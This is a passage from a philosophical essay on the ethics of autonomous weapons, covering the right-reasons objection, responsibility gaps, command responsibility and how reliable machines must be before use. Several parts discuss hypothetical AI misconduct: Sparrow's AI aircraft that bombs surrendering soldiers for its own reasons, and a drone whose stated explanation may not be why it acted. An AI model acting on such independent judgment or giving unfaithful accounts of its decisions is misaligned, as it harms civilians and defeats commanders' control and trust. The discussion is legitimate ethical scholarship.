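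Even before that, the objection proved less than it seemed to, because bad moral judgement is only one way to kill the wrong person. Purves and his co-authors distinguish three kinds of mistake. An empirical mistake is getting the facts wrong, such as taking a camera for a gun. A moral mistake is knowing all the facts but giving too little weight to the family in the kitchen. A practical mistake is deciding correctly but firing a second too late, or missing. They accept that machines might make far fewer empirical and practical mistakes than soldiers do. In the blog post's example, a soldier with sound moral judgement is slow and misreads the scene, so he attacks the wrong target 20% of the time, while a machine with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. It is hard to prefer the soldier just because his moral judgement is sound.

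### Two soldiers who kill only lawful targets

The right-reasons objection is meant to apply even if the machine's error rate is zero. It runs as follows.

1. Anyone who decides matters of life and death in war should decide for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons at all.
3. An autonomous weapon decides whom to kill.
4. There is therefore something wrong with using one, even if it attacks only the people a good soldier would attack.

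The second premise rests on two accounts of acting for a reason. According to the first, a belief and a desire must together produce the act. For example, a soldier fires because he wants to protect his comrades and believes that the man in front of him is about to shoot them. According to the second, the agent must treat some fact as counting in favour of the act. Purves and colleagues argue that a machine meets neither condition, because it has no beliefs or desires and no attitude to any fact.

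They defend the first premise with two cases. In one, a sociopath isn't a sadist, but he never sees the harm an act would do to other people as a reason against it. When a neighbouring state invades his country, he joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and kills scores of enemy soldiers while obeying the rules of distinction and proportionality. In the other, a racist soldier also fights in a just war and kills only lawful targets, but he does it because he hates their race.

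Most people find both men disturbing. If that is because neither man kills for the right reasons, they should object to autonomous weapons too. The sociopath is the better comparison, since the racist has a bad reason and a machine has none. But even the sociopath has some reasons, such as his love of orders. The comparison also assumes that he cannot grasp moral reasons, whereas some evidence suggests that psychopaths recognise them but don't care.

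But the unease could have other causes. Readers may doubt that a sociopath would keep obeying the law if his orders changed, although the story stipulates that he does obey it. They may also be judging the man rather than his actions. Suppose a decent soldier beside him would have shot the same enemy at the same moment. It seems odd to call only one of the shots permissible. It seems more natural to say that both were permissible and that the sociopath has a terrible character, a criticism that doesn't apply to a machine because it has no character.

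A second reply is that armies already contain some sociopaths, because recruiters can't screen them all out. Purves and his co-authors answer that tolerating a few is different from choosing to fight wars with large numbers of them. They make the same point using the example of a government that deliberately deploys racist soldiers, which makes hatred part of official policy rather than one man's private failing. Using autonomous weapons would also be a policy. Their answer addresses the point about numbers, but it still relies on the intuition that a lawful killing by such a soldier is wrong.

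Advocates might also welcome an agent that feels nothing, since it can't suffer over the terrible choices it has made. The *Blog of the APA* essay lists relief from such suffering as one reason to deploy these weapons. Purves and his co-authors conclude instead that a society should send to war only people who are reasonably able to make such choices.

### From right intention to right reasons

The paper also draws support from just war theory, which traditionally requires a government that goes to war to have the right intention as well as a just cause. A country under invasion may fight to protect its people, but it should not use the invasion as an excuse to seize its neighbour's oilfields. Purves and his co-authors extend this requirement to each soldier who kills. They cite Augustine and Thomas Aquinas, two founders of the tradition who cared about a soldier's state of mind, and Nagel,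 whose principle concerns the attacker's attitude.

*The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) objects that the traditional requirement covers only the political and military leaders who take a country to war. Soldiers act under orders, so it may be enough that their commanders have the right intention. A reply in the 2015 paper is that people still care about a police officer's intentions when she carries out official duties.

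Intention also differs from motive. Some moral rules about fighting depend on what the attacker intends. Many just war theorists think it is worse to bomb a town in order to kill its inhabitants than to bomb an arms factory knowing that the same number of neighbours will die. But the racist soldier and his decent comrade both intend to kill combatants, and differ only in their motives. To show that this matters, the paper borrows an example about a man who gives Mary flowers. He is being generous if he wants to cheer her up, and spiteful if he wants to make her boyfriend jealous. The example shows that a motive can make an act better or worse, but not that a bad motive makes the act impermissible, since people are allowed to give flowers out of spite.

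Two of the three authors later found a more serious problem with the objection. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins admit that it "cuts both ways", because a machine can't act for the wrong reasons either. If most soldiers kill from evil motives, a concern about motives is a reason to replace them with machines. Arkin's evidence about anger and revenge would then support both sides.

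Their solution is to require only the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not a soldier uses it. They suppose that soldiers on each side give up their right not to be attacked in return for the same concession from the enemy. A person can make that bargain only with someone who is able to have duties, which requires understanding what a human life is worth. They argue that even a very sophisticated weapon could no more make the bargain than a power drill could. It would have no life projects of its own and no fear of death, so it could not appreciate what people lose when they die. An officer who deploys it breaks the bargain and disrespects the people it kills.

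This version no longer depends on how often soldiers have good motives. It also changes the verdict on one of the original cases, because a racist who could act for moral reasons but doesn't may now keep his permission to kill. The sociopath loses his, which implies, implausibly, that killing lawful targets violates their rights when he does it but not when his comrades do, even if nobody on either side knows he is a sociopath. The bargain is also controversial, since some philosophers think that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause have no right to kill anyone. Skerker and colleagues offer it mainly to explain why people recoil from killing by robots, and one of them admits that he would not find it worse to be killed by a robot than by a terrorist.

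### Driverless cars and smart landmines

A driverless car may one day have to swerve into one person to avoid another. It won't do so for moral reasons, so the right-reasons objection seems to apply to it too. Purves and his co-authors distinguish the two cases on the grounds that engineers build cars to carry people safely and that a car would rarely face such a choice, whereas an autonomous weapon would kill routinely.

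Dombrovszki rejects both. He argues that a weapon's purpose may also be good, such as defending a country and bringing peace sooner. He also thinks that a comparison of how often the two machines make lethal decisions should count only accidental killings of noncombatants, because combatants are legitimate targets. This second point fails because the sociopathic soldier kills only legitimate targets, and the case is still supposed to be troubling. Dombrovszki adds that armies want machines with no moral sense, so the machines' likeness to a sociopath is "not a bug, but a feature". But an army might want sociopaths for the same reason, and that wouldn't make it right to recruit them.

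When a self-driving car kills someone, the death is an accident or a side effect of avoiding a worse accident, while an autonomous weapon's task is to kill the person it selects. The demand for good reasons is therefore more pressing for the weapon, but it still applies to the car. The 2015 paper accepts this and says that plausibly no autonomous system meets the standard for decisions about life and death.

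Landmines are a harder test for the right-reasons objection. Suppose engineers could build Hammes's discriminating mine, which explodes only under combatants and so, unlike an ordinary mine, spares children. The objection would count against this mine, because it selects whom to kill without the right reasons, but not against the ordinary mine, which doesn't select anyone.

Purves and his co-authors accept this consequence. They say that at least one serious objection applies to smart mines but not to ordinary ones, and that other considerations count too. Ordinary mines often break the rule of distinction, so smart mines would be a moral improvement in that respect. This avoids the absurd conclusion that armies must keep using the cruder weapon, but the position is still strange. A soldier who lays an ordinary mine presumably has a reason, such as stopping enemy troops from crossing a field,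 and that reason seems to cover whatever the mine does. If he lays a smart mine for the same reason, the deaths fit his reason better, because the software excludes people he never wanted to kill. It is unclear why adding the software should mean that his reason no longer counts.

### Whether the commander's reasons are enough

The same question arises for the drone over the village compound. Its commander may have had an excellent reason to launch it, which was to stop the mortar team. If his reason is enough to justify the killing, it doesn't matter that the drone has no reason of its own.

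Robillard thinks it is enough, and he argues against both the 2015 paper and Sparrow. He thinks the third premise is false because people make the decision. MacIntosh (2017) reaches a similar result without treating the robot as a mere tool. He compares sending a robot to sending a soldier who may be more or less obedient or morally discerning. In both cases a commander appoints a deputy he doesn't directly control, and morality and law already have ways of dealing with that. James Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also concludes that the right-reasons argument is unsound.

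Critics can answer that the sociopath's commander had good reasons too. If people are still uneasy about sending the sociopath, the commander's reasons have not removed the problem. Skerker and his co-authors add that permission to do something doesn't always include permission to delegate it. An accountant may read a client's financial records but may not send them to another firm, and an executive can't hand over a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. The client's privacy and the company's interests explain these limits, but neither explanation easily applies to a machine that would judge at least as well as the officer who sent it.

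A better answer is that the strength of the right-reasons objection depends on how much the commander's reason covers. If he sends a weapon to destroy radars in a stretch of desert, he has already considered nearly everything relevant to the killing. If he sends a drone to look for fighters in a town for a week, he has a reason for the mission but knows nothing about the man it finds on the fourth day. The drone's software then decides matters he never considered, such as whether this man is still fighting and whether his death is worth the risk to the people next door. The objection is therefore much stronger against the drone than against the weapon in the desert. It also has some force against a human officer who orders an attack without considering such questions.

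### A permanent reason that can lose

Purves and his co-authors call their two objections non-contingent, meaning that if their claims about morality and machines are correct, those claims hold for all future AI and "in every possible world where there are minds and morality". Either objection could still turn out to be false. A mathematician may likewise be wrong about a theorem, even though no invention could make a true theorem false.

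That claim is stronger than the arguments justify. The right-reasons objection would not apply to a machine that really had beliefs, desires and an understanding of moral reasons, and the authors concede that such a machine is barely possible. If they are right, better targeting alone won't answer the objection, which is enough to make it an objection in principle.

They also do not argue for an absolute ban. They call it a pro tanto reason, which other considerations could outweigh, for example if a machine made far fewer moral or practical mistakes than soldiers. They give no way to measure how strong the reason is. If it is strong, commanders should accept some extra mistaken killings to keep people in charge of the choice. If it is weak, it would matter only when machines and soldiers perform about equally well.

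### Machines that put reasons into words

Language models now write moral arguments, raise objections to them and change their answers in response. Suppose an army connects one to an armed drone, and it reports that it will hold fire because a man has dropped his rifle and raised his hands. A soldier might give the same explanation, but the explanation alone doesn't show that the model acted on that reason.

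The drone's explanation may have nothing to do with why it held fire. Engineers could test this by altering the video so that the man's hands stay down but nothing else changes. If the drone still held fire and gave the same explanation, the explanation was false. If it fired, the raised hands did affect the decision. But that isn't enough to show that the drone acted for a reason. A beam that stops a lift door from closing on someone's arm also responds to the arm, and nobody thinks the door acts out of concern for the passenger. Philosophers disagree about what else acting for a reason requires.

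Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, thinks acting for the right reasons requires the ability to step back from one's own goals and ask whether pursuing them would be right. He argues that a system trained to predict people's moral verdicts can't do this, because it only pursues the goal of matching them. This applies even if the system learned from particular cases and never used a general principle, so machine learning can answer the codifiability objection without answering the right-reasons objection. A drone trained on commanders' past decisions about civilian deaths could reproduce those decisions perfectly without being able to ask whether the commanders had been right. A language model can write that question down, but on Sparks's account the answer must also be able to change the machine's goals. He sees no reason to think engineers could never build a machine that meets this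 requirement.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, is more sceptical. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom giving a reason means making a commitment. Other people may challenge it, ask for a justification and stop trusting a speaker who can't give one. Fenoglio argues that a language model produces sentences people can use as reasons but makes no commitments itself, so people bear all the responsibility for those sentences, and that a more capable model would not change this. He considers experiments in which researchers planted a concept in a model's internal activity and checked whether the model could report it. The models showed some awareness of their own states, but it was very unreliable. He argues that even accurate self-reports would show only what causes a model's output, not that the model is committed to it.

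Fenoglio's test differs from the one in the 2015 paper. The sociopathic soldier can make promises, answer to a court martial and lose his comrades' trust, so he passes it even though he feels nothing for his victims. For Fenoglio, the answer also depends on a machine's place in human institutions, and he leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a place.

Other philosophers, Fenoglio reports, hold that a machine could in principle be a moral agent if its parts worked together in a complex enough way, even if it felt nothing. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot will sometimes make mistakes, and so must be able to understand blame and respond appropriately. Arkin's "guilt" variable does this only crudely, by counting complaints until it disables the weapon. A robot that could work out why people blamed it, and then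 behaved differently in new situations where the same considerations applied, would come much closer to acting for reasons.

Whether a machine could fully meet the standard of acting for reasons depends largely on whether beliefs and desires require consciousness. Skerker and his co-authors think they probably do. If so, good behaviour alone could never prove that a machine acts for reasons. If a belief is any state that functions as one, some future weapons may meet the standard, and today's most capable models may already meet part of it. A cheap drone that only matches camera images to a list of targets would not meet it on either view.

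An army that built a machine able to act for moral reasons would face new problems. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, argue that conscious machines might have moral standing, which would make it troubling to create them to do people's bidding. A machine that understood why killing is wrong might also refuse to kill, and the army would have to decide whether to allow that.

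## The case that no one would answer for a machine's mistakes

A court can try a soldier who kills prisoners, but if an autonomous weapon kills them after its designers and commander took every reasonable precaution, it is unclear whom the court should try. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes such cases, in which everyone does what they can to foresee failures but the weapon still attacks unlawfully because of the way it interacts with its surroundings. Many critics think this responsibility gap is reason enough to reject autonomous weapons.

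People are causally responsible for a death if their actions helped bring it about, legally responsible if a court may punish them or make them pay, and morally responsible if they deserve blame. Autonomous weapons leave no gap in causal responsibility, because somebody always designed the weapon and somebody launched it. Legislators can close a legal gap by passing a law, but a moral gap is harder to close because no law can make a person deserve blame.

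### From learning machines to a war crime

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this responsibility gap in 2004, in a paper about machines that learn. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his reasoning. When an ordinary machine goes wrong, people trace the error to the machine's designers, owners or operators, because they control how it works. This seems less fair if the machine has changed its own behaviour by learning from experience. Matthias concluded that people must either give up such machines or accept that they will do things for which nobody is responsible.

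In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow applied this argument to war, nine years before he published his argument about respect. In his example, an aircraft controlled by advanced AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has identified them correctly. It might bomb them to save the resources needed to guard prisoners, to frighten other soldiers, or even to avenge robots the enemy has destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge.

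This machine is far more independent than the drone over the village compound. It has something like beliefs, desires and values, and revises them as it learns. Sparrow accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007, such as cruise missiles that could pick out a target on arrival, raised no new question of responsibility.

His argument also depends on the premise that a war is just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians. He thinks respect for an enemy requires at least this, and that bereaved families are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He adds that the rules of war apply to people's decisions, so they have no force unless someone can be guilty of breaking them. A further, consequentialist reason is that armies will behave worse if nobody can prosecute their crimes.

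Sparrow objects to weapons that by their nature typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths they cause, and he thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines. He does not demand that someone be held responsible for every death, because accidents happen in every war.

The philosopher Stephen Kershnar doubts the premise. He argues that a woman about to die of natural causes may still use violence to defend other people, although nobody will be able to hold her to account if she makes a mistake. Kershnar expects the reply that she could still deserve blame after her death. He answers that anyone who wants someone to hold accountable can choose whoever deployed the robot, perhaps through strict liability, which applies even without fault. The Gradient objects that holding that person accountable would not show that they deserve blame. The objection is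 right, because Sparrow's premise is about whether anyone can justly be blamed, not whether anyone is available to punish.

### The programmer, the commander and the machine

Sparrow considers three candidates for blame and rejects each of them.

Sparrow would blame the programmers if they had been negligent, but he thinks they may have done nothing wrong. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army took on the risk by using it. More importantly, a machine that learns can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

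The comparison with parents is weak. Society stops blaming parents partly because grown children can answer for their own actions, which Sparrow thinks a machine cannot do. Unlike parents, engineers also design the machine to carry bombs. If they knew it might come to seek revenge, selling it could be negligent even with a warning. Courts may soon say more about what AI developers owe the public. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

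Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible. An artillery officer accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place, and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow thinks it would be fair to treat a commander the same way if an autonomous weapon were merely inaccurate. But the machine in his example chose to kill the prisoners, and the commander's orders influenced that choice without determining it. He argues that the more the machine decides for itself, the less fair it is to punish the officer who sent it.

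Keeping a person in the loop would help, but Sparrow doubts it would solve the whole problem. He describes research on cockpit displays in which AI interprets the radar data and shows the pilot which aircraft are probably hostile. If the display is wrong and the pilot shoots down a friendly aircraft, it may be unfair to blame the pilot, who had seconds to decide and no other information.

The last candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks that holding someone responsible requires being able to punish them, and that punishment requires suffering. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, give it electric shocks or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that moved people as human suffering does. If it turned out to be innocent, for example, they would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it. A robot like that would be a moral person,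 and sending it into battle would be as bad as sending a soldier, so the army would have gained nothing by building it.

The Gradient rejects the link between punishment and suffering. People punish one another partly to condemn what someone did, to teach the offender and to deter others, and a robot that felt no pain could still learn from condemnation. Disabling it after a war crime might therefore serve much of the purpose of punishment, and some people might even find it satisfying. In an experiment that The Gradient describes, a robot called Robovie wrongly insisted that players had lost a game. 65% of the players thought Robovie was at least somewhat accountable, while none thought the same of a vending machine.

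But players can be wrong about what a robot deserves, and correcting a robot's behaviour looks more like repair than justice. If Fenoglio is right that people remain responsible however capable machines become, putting the robot on trial would mostly distract attention from the people who sent it.

### Sending a weapon that nobody can predict

One reply to Sparrow starts from his own analogy between an autonomous weapon and a child soldier. He describes the child as too independent for anyone to fully control but too immature to be morally responsible, and writes that nobody is responsible when child soldiers kill civilians.

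Simpson and Müller think this is plainly false. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa, armed them and led them into massacres, and Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the people those children killed. Giving a dangerous tool to someone who lacks the competence to use it is negligent, like letting a learner drive alone. Simpson and Müller accept that gaps in responsibility exist in civilian life. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler, James Bulger, and perhaps nobody was fully responsible if the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But unlike Kony, the parents had not armed the children and sent them out to fight.

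By the same reasoning, a commander who knows that a weapon may behave unpredictably cannot say afterwards that he had no idea it would do something terrible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI agents in general, including autonomous weapons. It argues that for civil liability, a person needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. An agent's known unpredictability is therefore part of the foreseeable risk and does not excuse the person who used it.

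Arkin also holds that a human is always responsible. Wood (2024) says that in almost all cases one or more people will obviously be responsible for the decision to use the weapon and for everything that follows.

Wood (2026) explains how a commander can control a weapon that he cannot contact after launch. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, he describes an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from farmland, or use it there only at night, when farmers are indoors and enemy tanks may still be in the fields. He can also limit how far it flies and how long it searches. If he sends it over farms at noon, he is responsible for the farmers it kills. Wood compares this commander to someone who fires a gun blindly into the air, and who therefore controls the gun but uses it negligently.

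This account is convincing for most weapons that armies are likely to buy, but it does not cover the machines that worried Matthias. Wood assumes that people have ultimate control over the weapon's program, which he says rules out weapons that keep learning after launch. In effect, he accepts Matthias's choice and gives up those machines. Most AI systems today learn mainly during training, and an army can test a fixed version before using it. Testing cannot reveal everything a trained network might do, but the commander at least knows that the drone he launches runs the version that passed the tests.

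Careful commanders are a harder case for this reply than reckless ones. Suppose an army knows that a drone attacks the wrong people in 100 of every 1,000 strikes. A commander who sends it anyway is reckless and deserves blame for all 100. Engineers then reduce the figure to one in 1,000, while soldiers on the same missions would make 20 such mistakes. A commander who now chooses the drone may have acted well, and nobody may be to blame for the one remaining mistake. Better machines would make wrongful killings rarer, but might also increase the share of them for which nobody is to blame.

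Leveringhaus denies that the responsibility gap is enough to rule out autonomous weapons, although he thinks their unpredictability makes them a problem at present. His view seems right, because as long as the weapons are unpredictable, the people who use them are usually to blame for what goes wrong. A real gap is most likely once the weapons have become reliable, and by then the case for using them is stronger.

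### Command responsibility

A commander who deserves blame may still escape conviction. The obvious legal tool is command responsibility, under which a commander can be guilty of his subordinates' crimes. A prosecutor must show that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about their crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

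The doctrine of command responsibility assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime. *Warfare* notes that a machine has no guilty mind, which most serious crimes require. If a drone committed no crime, its commander did not fail to prevent one. It also makes little sense to require a commander to punish a drone. Lawyers could extend the doctrine to machines by analogy, but criminal courts are rightly reluctant to convict people by analogy.

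A prosecutor could instead charge the commander with his own crime of launching the attack. This works well if he intended the drone to kill prisoners, but less well if he only took a risk. The treaty that governs the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and the court's judges have tended to hold that recklessness is not enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, accepted that a reckless attack on civilians could be a war crime. So there is a legal gap in some courts, but it can also protect officers who use artillery recklessly. Governments could close it by making it a crime to use any weapon recklessly.

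Lawmakers could also make commanders strictly liable, as Kershnar suggests. Sparrow's complaint about unfairness is strongest against this proposal. He concludes that these weapons are unfair either to the people they kill, if nobody answers for the deaths, or to an officer who must answer for something he could not control. Making the state pay might be fairer. Under Additional Protocol I, each side in a war is already responsible for what members of its armed forces do and may have to compensate the victims. But compensation does not replace criminal trials. The Nuremberg tribunal said in 1946 that crimes against international law are committed "by men, not by abstract entities", and governments would have less reason to prevent massacres if they could settle every one with money.

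### Accepting the blame in advance

Punishing an officer might seem fairer if he had agreed to it. *A Moral Bind?* quotes and discusses an argument about this by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard. They accept that nobody can predict everything an autonomous weapon will do, but argue that people who design, develop or use one can still take responsibility beforehand for whatever happens, hoping that nothing goes wrong. They call this a "moral gambit". They insist that it must be voluntary, so an army may not order an officer to accept it, and that he must understand the technology and its risks.

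Taddeo and Blanchard would allow the gambit only for weapons that are not meant to kill. With lethal weapons, the officer risks other people's lives as well as his own reputation, and civilians have never agreed to that risk. Enemy soldiers may have given up their right not to be attacked, but Taddeo and Blanchard think they did so on the understanding that anyone who killed them would do it intentionally.

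The distinction is hard to maintain, because an officer who orders shelling also risks other people's lives, and some of his shells kill people he never meant to hit. If that can be permissible after careful precautions, unpredictability alone cannot make every use of a lethal autonomous weapon wrong. Whether a particular use is wrong also depends on how large the risk is and whether the officer had a safer choice.

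Volunteering for blame also does not make someone guilty. A man who agrees to pay his brother's fine does not become guilty of his brother's crime. Similarly, an officer can promise to resign, apologise or go to prison if the drone kills prisoners. If he took every reasonable precaution, the promise does not make him a murderer, though it gives the families someone to confront. It can also make him more careful before he launches.

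### Accidents that are nobody's fault

People already live with deaths for which nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller imagine a bridge that collapses and kills people after rain so heavy it falls only once in 300 years. If the engineers built the bridge properly, and making it stronger would have been wasteful, the deaths are tragic but nobody's fault. They compare them to deaths from lightning. In their view, an autonomous weapon could also fail without anyone being to blame, provided that regulators set a proper standard, engineers met it and commanders used the weapon within its limits.

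*From liability gaps to liability overlaps* points out that lightning is a natural event, whereas somebody chose to use the drone, and that choice may bring some responsibility with it. Simpson and Müller can accept this. In another of their examples, a company sells a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in a few patients. The company may owe those patients compensation even though it was right to sell the drug. An army could likewise owe an explanation and money to the families of people its drone killed by mistake, even if no one did anything wrong.

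This answers part of Sparrow's premise, because the families would learn who sent the weapon and why. The Gradient objects that treating weapons as engineering risks does not work for more independent machines. If an army trained its soldiers so well that they committed very few crimes, and one of them still murdered a prisoner, nobody would dismiss the murder as within the expected failure rate. The objection is sound for soldiers, who can choose to obey the law. It applies to a machine only if the machine also chooses in a sense that makes it blameworthy, and then there is no responsibility gap.

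Human mistakes can also leave no one to blame. A soldier at a checkpoint who shoots a family in a speeding car may deserve no blame if he reasonably took them for suicide bombers. Even deliberate crimes often go unpunished, since many of the American troops surveyed in Iraq said they would not report a comrade who killed an innocent person. A drone that recorded its sensor data and its commander's orders might make it easier to find the culprit, as long as the army did not control the only copy of the recording.

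Suppose that soldiers would wrongly kill 100 people in a campaign, and that courts could fairly convict someone for 60 of those deaths. Drones would wrongly kill 20, and nobody would be to blame for any of them. It is hard to believe that 80 more people should die so that someone can answer for more of the deaths. Most of those 80 would presumably rather live than have someone held responsible for killing them. For a consequentialist, blame matters mainly because it prevents future killings, and the death counts would already include that effect.

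However, if officers learned that nobody went to prison when a drone killed the wrong people, they might use drones for attacks they would never order a soldier to make, and the 20 deaths could become 200. The danger is greatest if drones are hard to investigate, since an officer could then present a deliberate massacre as a malfunction. So the responsibility gap is a serious practical reason for records, investigations and clear limits on use. As a moral objection, it gives at most one reason against using drones, and saving many lives could outweigh that reason.

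Philosophers call the converse worry a merit gap. If nobody deserves blame when a machine kills prisoners, perhaps nobody deserves praise when one spares a family by holding its fire, even though it may be destroyed as a result. This seems much less troubling, because the family survives whether or not anyone is praised, and no victim has a claim to see someone honoured. But it does expose an inconsistency in some defences of these weapons, which give an army credit for its drones' restraint without also blaming it for their mistakes.

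### What governments have affirmed

In 2019 governments in the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons affirmed that people must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". They said this applies throughout a weapon's life, from development to use.

A government that accepted the statement cannot consistently excuse an unlawful attack by saying that the software decided. But the statement is not a treaty, and it leaves open which person is responsible, how careless that person must have been, and what should happen if everyone was careful. It also does not refute Sparrow, who agrees that someone ought to be responsible but argues that with some weapons no one can fairly be held responsible.

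Later drafts from the talks address the problem by restricting the weapons. Wood quotes a 2025 text requiring that the weapons' effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them, and that the weapons operate under a responsible chain of command. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* separates the difficulty of finding out who is to blame from the problem of control being in the wrong place. Requiring traceable decisions helps investigators with the first problem, and requiring predictable effects helps keep control with the commander.

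An army that met these requirements could not use the aircraft in Sparrow's example, since nobody can adequately predict a weapon that might take revenge. It could still use a well-tested drone that very rarely killed the wrong person. When that happened, there might be someone to explain the death and pay compensation, but nobody who deserved to go to prison for it.

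## Whether a machine must be faultless or only better than a soldier

Even a well-tested drone will sometimes kill the wrong person. Arkin thinks an army may use it anyway if it obeys the law of war better than soldiers would and is no worse at carrying out the mission. He needs the second condition because a weapon that never fired would never break the law.

The argument that armies may use a machine because it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier assumes that harm is permissible if someone else would have done more. People don't usually accept this. A drunk driver who runs over one pedestrian is not excused because someone else driving in his place would have hit two.

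### Two civilians or three

Sparrow objects with a hypothetical case in which soldiers typically kill three civilians for every ten combatants. A soldier who deliberately or negligently killed only two could not defend himself by citing the others' record. Sparrow suggests that the right standard for such killings is perfection, which is reasonable to demand because any soldier could refrain from attacking civilians deliberately or negligently, even if many don't. He concludes that only someone who cares solely about the number of civilian deaths could defend sending a machine that will probably break the rules.

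He is right about deliberate and negligent killings, but soldiers also make mistakes that no amount of care would prevent, such as reasonably believing that a family in a speeding car are suicide bombers. Nobody can demand that soldiers never make such mistakes, and the law of war requires only feasible precautions.

A machine has no malice and cannot neglect a duty, so whether its mistakes are negligent depends on the people responsible for it. Suppose drones kill two civilians for every ten combatants, where soldiers would kill three. If the army ignored a software fix that would have reduced the civilian deaths from two to one, the extra death is negligent, even though soldiers would have killed more. If nobody knows how to do better, and the target is important enough to justify the risk, the deaths are more like the soldier's mistake about the car.

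Sparrow could answer that the commander knows in advance that the drones will attack some civilians. But a commander who sends a thousand soldiers knows the same about them, and expecting some errors is different from being careless about them. The objection is stronger when the commander could have waited or called off the attack but uses the comparison with soldiers to avoid considering those options.

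*Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) described three possible standards for how reliably a machine should recognise surrender. The lowest is what soldiers actually achieve in the field. The middle one is what they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort to check before firing. The highest is near perfection, rather than perfection, because nobody could prove a machine 100% reliable. Sparrow did not choose between them, but he thought consequentialists should accept the lowest, while people who base the rules of war on duties and rights should insist on at least the middle one, because an army owes a surrendering person no less when it sends a robot instead of a soldier.

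In an invented example, an army's present soldiers fire on 10 of every 100 people who try to surrender, careful soldiers would fire on 4, and a robot fires on 6. The robot meets the lowest standard, doing better than present soldiers, but fails the middle one, doing as well as careful soldiers. If the army has only its present soldiers to send, rejecting the robot leads to four more deaths for every 100 people who try to surrender. But if a few months of training would make those soldiers careful, using the robot instead leads to two more deaths.

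Sparrow argues that machines should be nearly perfect because people have limited senses and minds, while a machine's performance has no obvious upper limit. That is a good reason to keep improving machines, but it does not show that an imperfect one is worse than the soldier it replaces. Artillery is also far from perfect, so anyone who applied this standard consistently would have to give up artillery and other imperfect weapons too.

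### Who bears the risk

Simpson and Müller look for a standard between a simple body count and perfection. They borrow the engineering term "tolerance level" for how reliable a weapon ought to be. They argue that this level can allow some mistakes, perhaps one attack on a noncombatant for every 100 on combatants, if the weapon meets two conditions. It must put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and engineers must make the remaining risk as low as feasible. The army that ignored the software fix would fail the second condition.

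They also care about who bears the risk. To show why, they compare policies for protecting 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying. The philosopher James Lenman devised policies E and F.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 1 + 10 = 11 |
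| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes the risk to a million people five times greater for the benefit of everyone else. Simpson and Müller think nobody could justify that to the million. Policy G also distributes risk unequally, but it leaves everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller would prefer H, which spreads the same number of deaths evenly, but they think war does not offer that choice. Autonomous weapons remove all the risk to one side's soldiers and only some of the risk to the other side's civilians. They therefore liken a sufficiently reliable weapon to G and accept it.

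A weapon that wrongly kills fewer people than soldiers would could still put one group of civilians in more danger. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill 30 people in a district, including two shepherds, who carry rifles to protect their flocks. Drones would wrongly kill only 20, but 15 of them would be shepherds. Total wrongful deaths would fall by a third, but more than seven times as many shepherds would die. An army that published only the total would hide the increase in shepherds' deaths.

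Simpson and Müller compare war fought with autonomous weapons to war fought by people, not to peace. They liken the weapons to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might collapse, but the villagers are still better off if a collapse is less likely to drown them than the floods were. An important difference in war is that the army offering the safer weapon is also the source of the danger.

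### What the people in danger would choose

Some defenders of armed drones cite the wishes of the people who live under them. Brian Williams, who wrote a book about the CIA's drone war, argued that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes on militants to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. If the people at risk want the safer weapon, it seems strange for critics to refuse it on their behalf.

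Sparrow calls this argument a red herring. He imagines civilians in Sudan whose home has become a battlefield for a foreign army, perhaps through no fault of their own. They can face either autonomous weapons or poorly trained, heavily armed 19-year-olds. It would be rational for them to prefer the weapons if the weapons were less likely to kill them. But the army is in effect telling the civilians to accept one threat or face a worse one, so Sparrow thinks their consent is coerced, like that of a robbery victim who chooses a punch over a stabbing.

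This is a good reply to anyone who thinks consent justifies the attack, but preferences may still matter if something else justifies it. Suppose police have good reason to storm a building where gunmen hold hostages, and one of their two squads shoots far fewer bystanders. The hostages have not consented to the raid, but their preference for the careful squad is surely a reason to send it.

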